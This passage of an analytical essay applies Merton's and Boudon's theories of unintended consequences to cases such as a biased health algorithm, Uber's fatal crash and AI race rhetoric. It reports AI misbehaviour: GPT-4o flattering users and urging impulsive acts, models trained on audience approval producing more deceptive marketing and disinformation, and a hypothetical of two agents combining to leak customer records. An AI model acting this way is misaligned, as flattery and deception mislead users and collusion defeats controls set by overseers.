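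Fortune (2016) reports that critics widely attacked the official account's emphasis on the mutual fund's sale, and that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts traded, contested it. In 2016 the trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one plans to cancel. The CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16* describes an order finding that his conduct contributed to the extreme imbalance between buyers and sellers that day.

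Not everyone involved was therefore innocent. But a spoofer tries to shift the price a little for profit and has no obvious reason to want the market to collapse. Misuse probably contributed to a result that nobody intended, though how much is still uncertain, and the authorities took years even to identify Sarao. This was one of Merton's practical difficulties, that it can be hard to establish what an action caused even after the event.

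### How people go wrong with the facts in front of them

Merton held that error can enter at any of four stages of an action. Suppose a hospital buys a program that warns nurses when a patient is about to become dangerously ill. The hospital may misjudge its present situation by assuming that its records are complete when night staff enter their readings hours late. It may misjudge what will happen next by expecting nurses to respond to the fiftieth false alarm as they did to the first. It may choose the wrong action, such as buying a program designed for another kind of patient. Or it may carry out a good plan badly by connecting the program to the wrong measurements. Knowing more about how the program works would do little to prevent most of these mistakes.

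One common error is to assume that what worked before will work again. Merton thought this understandable, because people form habits from actions that usually work. But repetition makes an action automatic, so people stop asking whether it suits the circumstances and keep doing it after the circumstances have changed.

Another error is to consider only part of the situation. Someone may simply neglect to look at everything relevant. In extreme cases, which Merton left to psychiatrists, they refuse or are unable to consider certain facts at all. Wishful thinking also distorts how people see the situation and what they expect to follow.

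### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra care to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are expensive, so they use software to choose among patients. By industry estimates, companies apply such software to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one such algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicts, and records of what happened to the patients. Outside researchers seldom get this information.

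A study examined 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider others with above-average scores. The algorithm did not use race, but Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients, which meant that Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

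The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost in the following year, and the hospital read this as a prediction of how much care the patient would need. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty, poor access to care and distrust of doctors can all keep sick people from receiving treatment, which lowers their costs. Even an accurate forecast of costs would therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients.

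To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Doctors made many of the final decisions and could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. A random draw from patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health, 29.2 per cent.

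The cause of this harm is open to argument. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later article, attributes it to missing knowledge. It suggests that data scientists may not have realised how unequal access would affect costs, that compliance teams may not have known how to check for this, and that doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of past treatment. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the remedy is mainly education.

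Error better describes what the industry as a whole did. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, and anyone who compared costs with illnesses in the developers' own data could have seen the gap. The mistake was the choice of what to predict, and it involved both of the habits of mind that Merton described. Predicting costs was such standard practice that the Society of Actuaries graded the ten most widely used algorithms on how well they did it. That grade covered only part of the situation, so an algorithm could score well while missing patients it was meant to find. An individual data scientist may still have been ignorant, since many members of a profession can be unaware of what others in it know.

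Later work by the manufacturer and the researchers supports this diagnosis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering almost 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The disparity was therefore not confined to the one hospital in the original study. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the data and the training method but changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. They planned to put an improved version into use, and the researchers worked on it without pay.

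The correction required someone to ask a different question but needed little new information. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* reanalyses the case and shows that a program trained on a poor substitute for the real goal may even do better with fewer facts about each person. Distance from the nearest hospital, for example, might predict low spending without predicting good health, so a program that used it would pass over sick people in remote areas.

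Checking for such errors has also become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified costs as the biased target from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data. Somebody still has to suspect the target and propose alternatives for comparison. According to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, Congress requested a federal review in 2020 of how health algorithms use race and ethnicity. A rule against using race would not have caught this algorithm because race was not one of its inputs.

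The hospital's records at least made it possible to discover the error. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) discusses decisions where mistakes are much harder to detect, such as when a government uses a language model to plan a long-term strategy. If the plan turns out badly, it is hard to tell whether the cause was bad advice or bad luck. People who don't notice the model's mistakes keep trusting it, so they check it less and use it more. Relying on the model can therefore become a habit without ever having worked, unlike the habits Merton described, which had worked in the past.

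### What testing one AI agent can reveal

Most developers test their systems separately. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) object that these systems will soon interact. Several works from 2025 and 2026 try to identify what separate tests miss.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can each be unable to do something forbidden but able to do it together. Suppose a company has one agent that can read customers' records but cannot contact anyone outside, and another that can send emails but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but they can do it together if the first can pass text to the second. The paper's own example has three capabilities, one of which requires the other two.

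The proof depends on the fact that a single step can require two capabilities at once, which makes it insufficient to test each agent separately. If every capability led to the next one by itself, at least one of the agents could already reach alone anything that the two could reach together, and separate tests would be enough. Designing each agent more carefully cannot remove this gap in general. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result with pairs of agents that are safe on every possible input when run alone but unsafe when run together.

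These proofs show that something can happen, but not how often it does. Testing agents separately is still useful, because it can show that an agent is dangerous by itself and establish what it can do. In the example of the leaked records, anyone who compared the two lists of abilities would see the danger. But the number of combinations to compare grows quickly. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so checking them runs into the problem Merton described, that getting the knowledge takes too much work.

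Testing agents separately can support some predictions about a whole system. If ten agents handle a task in turn, each gets its step right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. But the errors may not be independent. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) points out that one model's output becomes the next model's input, so a small deviation can grow as it passes along. A later agent might also catch the mistake. Tests in which every agent receives clean input cannot show which of these will happen.

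*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and holds that evaluations of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks between agents. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, similarly define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its separate parts. Neither statement separates the two situations that Merton distinguishes. Nobody could have predicted the booksellers' spiral from one program, but anyone who had both rules could have predicted it with a single multiplication. Predicting the flash crash would have required the exact timing of the orders as well as a complete set of rules. Testing agents together can remove the kind of ignorance in the booksellers' case, but it helps much less with complexity, because a test covers only a few of the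 ways events might unfold.

Joint testing also cannot prove that a system is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* treats a group of agents as one bigger agent, subject to the same limits on verification as a single agent. Often nobody can assemble the group for testing beforehand, because agents that belong to different companies may first interact after deployment.

Experts disagree about how serious this is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts, one of whom predicted that people would lose track of millions of agents "producing emergent patterns/behavior we never foresaw or intended". Another comment was that proper controls on deployed systems could limit cyberattacks by groups of agents. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they largely left out the possible benefits of many interacting agents,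 such as greater robustness.

Two other methods can help when nobody can test the whole system in advance. Darius and colleagues build scenarios from published research, including one in which trading agents in an electricity grid copy one another and destabilise the market. A scenario can alert an operator to a kind of harm that no test of a single agent would suggest, though it cannot show how likely that harm is. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* recommends monitoring the system while it runs, to measure how far one agent's influence spreads and whether human corrections reach the whole group. An operator who can also stop the system can act on a failure before understanding it. The automatic five-second halt in 2010 came almost five months before the regulators' staff published their explanation of the crash.

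## Harm from immediate interest, fixed values and public predictions

People can also miss a harm they have the facts and reasoning ability to foresee, because they want something else too much to look. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which concern with an immediate result shuts out thought about further ones. A student who stays up all night to finish an essay may hand it in on time and then fail an exam in the morning. The student knew about the exam and could have predicted the effect of not sleeping, but was thinking about the essay.

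Merton observed that such an act can be both rational and irrational, because it is a sensible way to reach one goal but damages other things the person values. Someone who badly wants a result has good reason to study the situation carefully, but strong desire biases people and leads them to skip the study.

Harm from immediate interest differs from a collective dilemma, in which each actor does what is best individually and together they produce a result that they all dislike. An actor in a collective dilemma may foresee that result and still go ahead, because stopping alone would achieve little. An actor absorbed in an immediate interest has not considered the further result, so pointing it out could change what the actor does. But if the harm falls on other people, the actor may notice it and carry on, knowingly accepting the harm.

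### Uber's emergency braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

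The official investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), published nine months later, gave more technical reasons. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements with each change. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path correctly.

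The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was programmed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

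Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had built in. Both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's self-driving system, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

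Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees in 2018 and saw internal emails that support both explanations. In November 2017 a member of the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a year-end demonstration. Two days later several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. They said this was for safety, because sudden manoeuvres could endanger other road users and the human operator would take over in a real emergency. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also produce a smoother ride. *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* reports that the decision was partly motivated by a wish to impress the chief executive. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't show how much the wish mattered.

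On this evidence, the engineers knowingly accepted missed emergencies in exchange for fewer false alarms. But Uber assumed, without enough thought, that an operator would be watching the road. A few months before the crash, it had gone from two operators in each car to one, which let it log more miles without hiring more people. The remaining operator also had to note the car's problems on a tablet. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised how people who supervise automation stop paying attention.

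The operator fits Merton's description more closely than the engineers do. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. She had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. About 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

Uber later moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It also let its own software brake hard to reduce the impact of an unavoidable crash. Uber didn't need a competitor's agreement for either change, which is a good reason not to call the crash a collective dilemma. But by then a woman had died and Arizona had suspended Uber's tests, so the company had much less to lose by being careful.

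### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

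Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged flattery, but its release process had no test for it, so managers had to weigh favourable results against a few people's impressions. They released the update, which OpenAI soon described as "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which closely matches Merton's third cause, immediate interest.

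A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), suggests that the managers had a clearer warning. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The version OpenAI released had stood out in trials because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it prolonged conversations and praised people too readily. Three employees said the team had set up an internal channel to discuss this problem.

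OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged flattery. Both accounts may be accurate if the team's discussion never entered the formal test results. Managers overruled a specific warning if they had heard that the model flattered people, but they overlooked the harm if they had heard only that it felt odd. In either case, nobody needed to ask for flattery, because users' ratings rewarded it in training and the trials then favoured the version that brought people back.

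OpenAI then made a knowing trade-off. It went back to a version from March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering. Going back further would have lost the company recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was available for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases, and a crisis during a conversation does not prove that the conversation caused it. But people inside the company knew of the general danger. Some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", according to Gretchen Krueger, who had worked there on policy research.

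In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Two months later the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Users also had immediate interests. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1 per cent of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) reported that some of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold.

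Immediate interest explains the April fault well, because managers corrected the worst of it within days once they paid attention. It explains OpenAI's later choices less well, because by October the company knew what harm pursuing daily use could cause. OpenAI promised to let testers' doubts block a release even when trials with users look good. That promise helps against inattention, since it forces managers to consider the doubts before they decide. It will help less if managers understand the harm but fear losing users to a rival.

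### Training models to win an audience

The GPT-4o update involved several changes at once, so the effect of rewarding approval is hard to isolate. El and Zou (2025) studied that effect experimentally in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. Another language model simulated an audience of 20 characters, who chose between pairs of messages.

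El and Zou trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. Afterwards, a separate model checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for signs of deception and other harm.

The headline results are that a 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split against the untrained model, whereas the increases in harm are relative to rates that were mostly low:

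| | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misleading sales pitches (Llama)** | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| **Election disinformation (Qwen)** | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| **Social media disinformation (Qwen)** | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| **Social media disinformation (Llama)** | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The trained model made about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand. This result is weak, because in two of El and Zou's three runs the trained and untrained models both scored 2.54 per cent. The election headline combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation, but this does not exaggerate the finding much, because Llama's own disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent. Qwen's social media disinformation rose much more, and did so in every run, but Llama's fell on the same task.

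The checking model counted a post as disinformation only if it contained numbers that were not in the source. It would flag a post that raised a death toll from 78 to 80, but it would overlook a lie without numbers and would flag a true figure from elsewhere. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by short biographies. On average, misleading pitches and populist language still increased, by 18.0 and 19.3 per cent, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

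The gain in persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent. El and Zou did not test whether real customers would punish invented claims once they discovered them.

The paper's title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the god Moloch as a name for competition that drives everyone to sacrifice something they value. The experiment shows how harm can arise when training rewards approval and nothing penalises inaccuracy. It does not show a competitive trap, because no firm in it responded to another firm's dishonesty, and a monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model in the same way and get the same result. Nobody in the experiment was weighing honesty against sales, so whether a real case involves inattention depends on the company, which may not notice the deception if it measures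 only sales, but has made a trade-off if it measures the deception and releases the model anyway. A company could also penalise false claims during training, as El and Zou suggest, though they warn that no set of checks will catch every kind of harm.

### When duty shuts out thought about results

Merton's fourth cause is basic values. People sometimes do not consider the consequences of an act because they feel that their values require it. Unlike someone with an immediate interest, who wants a particular result, they may care little about results and be satisfied to have done their duty. An example would be a researcher who publishes every model because they believe knowledge should be free, without asking who might use it.

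Acting on a value can set off changes that weaken it. Merton took his main example from the sociologist Max Weber. Ascetic Protestants worked hard and spent little because their faith required it. This made them rich, and their wealth gradually undermined their asceticism.

Critics similarly argue that the founders of some leading AI companies attracted talent and money to the technology they feared and pushed others to move faster. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose staff worried about the safety of advanced AI. In 2021 a group of its former employees founded Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose. The critics' best evidence is ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 set off an investment boom and put OpenAI into direct competition with Google.

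The founders reply that less careful rivals would have built the technology anyway. They add that leading developers can study the most capable models and influence standards and laws. Altman made the first argument in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the late stages of development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to success before it did, and to help that project instead. Anthropic has said that it held back an early version of its model Claude in 2022, partly to avoid speeding up AI progress.

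This reply may be wrong, but it is an argument about consequences. People who wrote down their fear of a race had not ignored the risk out of duty. If they did speed up AI, they either accepted this as the lesser evil or made an error about how rivals would respond. How much they sped it up is hard to establish. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT relies, in 2017, and Google had its own chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. This suggests that the technology was coming anyway. But Google had not released its chatbot to the general public, so OpenAI probably did make commercial competition start sooner.

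Basic values may explain more about what happened later. An employee who believes that the mission is vital may treat anything that keeps the company in the lead as a duty, and stop asking whether the lead still makes AI safer. One way to check for this is to ask what evidence would persuade the company to slow down or stop. If its leaders can name such evidence and are looking for it, they are still thinking about results.

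OpenAI's history also resembles Weber's example. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, tracking how often people used ChatGPT was controversial inside the company in early 2023, but by April 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success. By then OpenAI had hired thousands of people, many from companies that try to keep users looking at a screen. OpenAI had needed money to pursue its original purpose, and it took on other purposes from the business that supplied the money.

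### Predictions that change what they predict

The last of Merton's five causes is public prediction. People can hear a prediction about themselves and change what they do, so the prediction can affect the outcome, unlike a forecast of when Halley's comet will return. Merton argued that when Karl Marx predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer, socialists spread the message and workers organised, and their collective bargaining slowed the trend. Merton later wrote about the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a false rumour that a bank is failing can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins the bank.

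Merton's claim about Marx is hard to prove. Trade unions existed before Marx wrote, and wages rose partly because industry became more productive. A prediction that failed because people acted on it also looks much like one that was wrong. The same problem affects warnings about AI. If a feared disaster does not happen, some people will credit the precautions and others will conclude there was never any danger.

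Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues put the idea into mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In ordinary machine learning, a model predicts outcomes that do not depend on the prediction. In their version, using the model changes the outcomes. Suppose a bank forecasts that a share *f* of a group of borrowers will default, and charges more interest when *f* is higher. The extra interest makes repayment harder, so the share who actually default is

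0.05 + 0.5 × *f*

If the bank forecasts a default rate of 5 per cent, 7.5 per cent of borrowers default. It updates its forecast to 7.5 per cent, and 8.75 per cent default. The forecasts climb towards 10 per cent and settle there, because a forecast of 10 per cent produces a default rate of 10 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the measure of error is well behaved. Retraining reaches one here because each extra percentage point in the forecast adds only half a point to the default rate.

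A stable forecast may not be the best one. If the bank had forecast no defaults, it would have charged less, and only 5 per cent of the borrowers would have defaulted. Its average squared error would also have been smaller, at 0.05 instead of 0.09, because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly all borrowers repay. The stable forecast looks perfectly accurate, although it caused half of the defaults it predicts. To discover this, the bank would have to charge some similar borrowers a lower rate and compare the results, because its existing records match its forecasts.

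The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public prediction can allow for people's reactions and still be correct, provided that the response is smooth and the forecaster knows what it will be. Suppose that 45 per cent of workers would become poor without a forecast, and that each percentage point in a public forecast prompts enough organising to prevent half a point of poverty. If the forecast were 45 per cent, only 22.5 per cent would become poor. A forecast of 30 per cent would be correct, because it would prevent 15 points of poverty. In practice, forecasters rarely know the response this precisely.

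### Whether talk of an AI race helps cause one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if no race were under way. People who believe they are in a race have less reason to share safety research or talk to rivals, and they start to see caution as losing. A country that hears its rival talk about winning may speed up, which confirms the rival's fears.

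The Cold War offers a partial precedent. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful. The United States still built about a thousand missiles of one type alone, and the Soviet Union later expanded its own force. The false belief in a "missile gap" contributed to this buildup by making restraint politically harder, but so did the existing rivalry between the two countries.

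Others hold that the AI race is real and that denying it would be dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI far beyond human ability would give a decisive military advantage, so the United States must stay ahead of China. Responding to this line of thought in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was racing towards such a system, and feared that American talk of a race might persuade it to start. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, had argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but that fear of falling behind could still lead countries to use systems they had not tested properly.

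Much of the rivalry would exist even if nobody called it a race. Companies expect large profits from AI, and armies want faster weapons. Talk of a race probably matters most where rivals cannot observe one another. An AI company can test a competitor's public model on the day of its release, so a false claim about that model will not last long. A government has much less reliable information about another country's secret military programmes, so it has to rely more on what people say about them.

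Predictions that cooperation will fail can also be self-fulfilling, because a government that expects its rival to cheat has little reason to negotiate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that rivals have sometimes cooperated, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They think such agreements become possible when leaders recognise that they share a danger, even if they still see each other as competitors.

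## Harm from reasonable choices added together

When prices are rising, someone who will need a washing machine next month has a good reason to buy it now. Each early purchase adds slightly to demand, and millions of them together help keep inflation going. Raymond Boudon's 1977 book on unintended effects opens with a general version of this example, which is quoted in *O estudo dos efeitos não intencionais da ação intencional na teoria sociológica* (Higgins, 2011). Even a shopper who understood the economics perfectly would buy early, because waiting would cost money and have no noticeable effect on inflation. The harm therefore doesn't depend on shoppers being ignorant, mistaken or too absorbed to think ahead.

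Boudon called this kind of result a composition effect. It comes from many people's combined actions, and none of them was aiming at it. A perverse effect is an unwelcome composition effect. Boudon often used the term for welcome results too, but Cristiano's proposal to keep it for harmful ones is clearer.

Under this definition, people may foresee the harm as long as they don't aim to cause it. The abstract of *Nécessaire mais non suffisante* (Favre, 1980) describes perverse effects as both unintended and unforeseen, but that would exclude the harm caused by shoppers who buy early because they expect prices to rise. Companies that expect a shortage of AI chips may likewise order more than they currently need, which makes the shortage worse.

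### Aims, results and roles

Boudon classified these effects by whether the people involved achieve their own aims and whether the collective result is good or bad:

| | Good collective result | Bad collective result |
|---|---|---|
| **People achieve their aims** | Young people study longer to get better jobs, and the economy becomes more productive | Shoppers save money by buying early, and inflation continues |
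| **People miss their aims** | Telecoms companies lose money by laying too much cable, and later users get cheap connections | Two companies cut testing to overtake each other, neither gets ahead, and both products are less safe |

The education example comes from Boudon, who noted that the same choices also raise the cost of education, so one set of actions can have both good and bad effects. Often only some people achieve their aims, as when colleagues compete for a promotion.

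The table matters for oversight because people who miss their aims have more reason than people who achieve them to want a rule that binds everyone. The two companies, for example, might both welcome a compulsory testing period.

Boudon also distinguished two settings. In a system of roles, people act in positions that carry duties, such as nurse, judge or a company's head of safety. In a system of interdependence, they affect one another without acting in assigned roles, as shoppers do. Higgins explains that Boudon took his labels for the corresponding models from eighteenth-century political philosophy. Actions that need nobody's consent belong to a "state of nature", and actions under agreed rules to a "state of contract".

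The distinction resembles the one between an organised group and a market, but many AI cases involve both. The engineers at a developer have roles, but the developer competes with other companies in a system of interdependence. Its managers can therefore fix a bad approval process on their own, but not the competitive pressure to release early.

### How more prizes can produce more losers

During the Second World War, 47 per cent of men in the US Army's air force had been promoted two years after joining, compared with 24 per cent of military policemen. Yet soldiers were less satisfied with their chances of promotion in the branches where those chances were better. Boudon proposed a model that could explain this without assuming that the soldiers were confused.

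Suppose that 20 people may each pay 1 to compete for prizes worth 6. If there are more competitors than prizes, a lottery decides who wins. With two prizes and *n* competitors, the average gain from competing is

2 × 6 / *n* − 1

The expected gain from competing is positive when fewer than 12 people compete and zero when exactly 12 do. If nobody knows what the others will choose, then in equilibrium each person competes with a probability of about 60 per cent. On average 12 people compete and 10 of them lose. With five prizes, each person expects to gain even if all 20 compete, since 5 × 6 / 20 − 1 is 0.5. All 20 therefore compete, and 15 lose.

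| Prizes | Competitors | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 18 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |

At first, each extra prize attracts six more competitors, five of whom lose. Once everybody is competing, each extra prize removes one loser. It takes ten prizes to bring the number of losers back to where it was with two.

A group can have more losers without being poorer. With two prizes, the competitors together pay 12 for prizes worth 12, so the group gains nothing. With five, they pay 20 for prizes worth 30, a gain of 10. Boudon's claim is about frustration, and it also assumes that losers resent the winners because both paid the same price, while people who stayed out do not mind.

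The sociologist Werner Raub, in a chapter of Manzo's *Boudon Reexamined* (2025), shows that more valuable prizes can have the same effect. If ten people can each pay 1 to compete for four prizes worth 2 each, some stay out. If the prizes are worth 3 each, all ten compete and six lose. Raub also stresses that better opportunities often reduce frustration, so the model predicts Boudon's paradox only under certain conditions.

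### Testing the model on real people

*The Logic of Relative Frustration* (Berger and Diekmann, 2011) reports an early experiment in which 72 students, in groups of six, could compete for one, two or five prizes. When there were two prizes instead of one, the share of students who competed rose from 36 to 55 per cent, but the share who lost rose only from 21 to 23 per cent. With five prizes, the share who lost fell to 10 per cent. The students competed more cautiously than the model predicted, especially when there were two prizes.

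A later article, also called *The Logic of Relative Frustration* (Berger and Diekmann, 2015), reports mixed results from three laboratory experiments. The share of losers stayed the same or rose only slightly as opportunities improved. Frustration did increase on a measure that took account of all the differences between people's results, not just the share of losers.

Berger, Diekmann and Stefan Wehrli then ran a much larger test online with 2,114 Americans, which they describe in Manzo's volume. Each person could either take a dollar or compete for two dollars and receive 55 cents if they lost. In groups of 20, the results were:

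| Prizes | Competed (predicted) | Competed (actual) | Lost (predicted) | Lost (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 16% | 58% | 11% | 53% |
| **7** | 100% | 73% | 65% | 38% |
| **15** | 100% | 85% | 25% | 11% |

The model predicted that the share of losers would rise and then fall, but it fell throughout, including in groups of six. The biggest surprise was how many people competed for a single prize. About 12 did, and each could expect 67 cents on average, when staying out would have earned them a dollar for certain. But too few people competed for seven prizes. If all 20 had competed, each would have gained only about 6 cents on average over staying out, so a modest dislike of risk might explain part of the shortfall.

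Boudon's assumption about losers had more support. On a scale from 0 to 10, losers reported about 2.7 points more frustration than people who had not competed. Participants could also pay to destroy part of another person's earnings, and about 52 per cent of losers did so, compared with 40 per cent of winners and 22 per cent of people who had not competed. Because a lottery decided who won, the extra hostility of losers probably came from losing. But people who choose to compete may also be more aggressive to begin with, which could explain why winners were more hostile than those who stayed out.

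Many participants in the groups with the most prizes dropped out, so those results are less reliable. Each person also played only once, whereas a job seeker can learn from earlier rejections. So far, the experiments support Boudon's account of how losing feels but not his prediction that better opportunities will produce more losers.

### Job applicants who use AI

AI makes it easier to compete for a job. An applicant who used to spend an evening on a cover letter can now get one from a chatbot in minutes. In the example with two prizes, suppose the effort of competing falls from 1 to 0.5. All 20 people now compete, because each still gains an average of 2 × 6 / 20 − 0.5, or 0.1. The number of losers rises from 10 to 18, while the number of prizes stays at two.

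Each rejected applicant has wasted half as much effort as before, so total frustration would not necessarily increase. A person may mind a rejection less after five minutes' work than after a whole evening's. But employers have more work. An employer with two vacancies now has 20 letters to read instead of 12, and may buy software to reject most of them. If applicants learn that software reads their letters, they have even less reason to write them themselves.

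An individual applicant would gain little by refusing to use AI, because the others would still send their letters and the employer would still be short of time. Boudon found something similar in education, where each person needed more schooling to reach the same position as the number of qualified people grew faster than the number of good jobs. A polished letter may likewise change from an advantage into a requirement.

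The model leaves out what employers lose when letters take little effort to write. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied this in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), using applications on the website Freelancer.com. Before language models were widely available, employers there valued letters tailored to the job, partly because better workers were more likely to make the effort of writing one. Afterwards, employers no longer paid extra for such letters. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where letters reveal nothing about ability, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, which made hiring more like Boudon's lottery. The simulation covers one market for short contracts, where an employer might know little about a worker beyond the application. An interview or a trial day would restore some of the lost information.

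### The prisoner's dilemma

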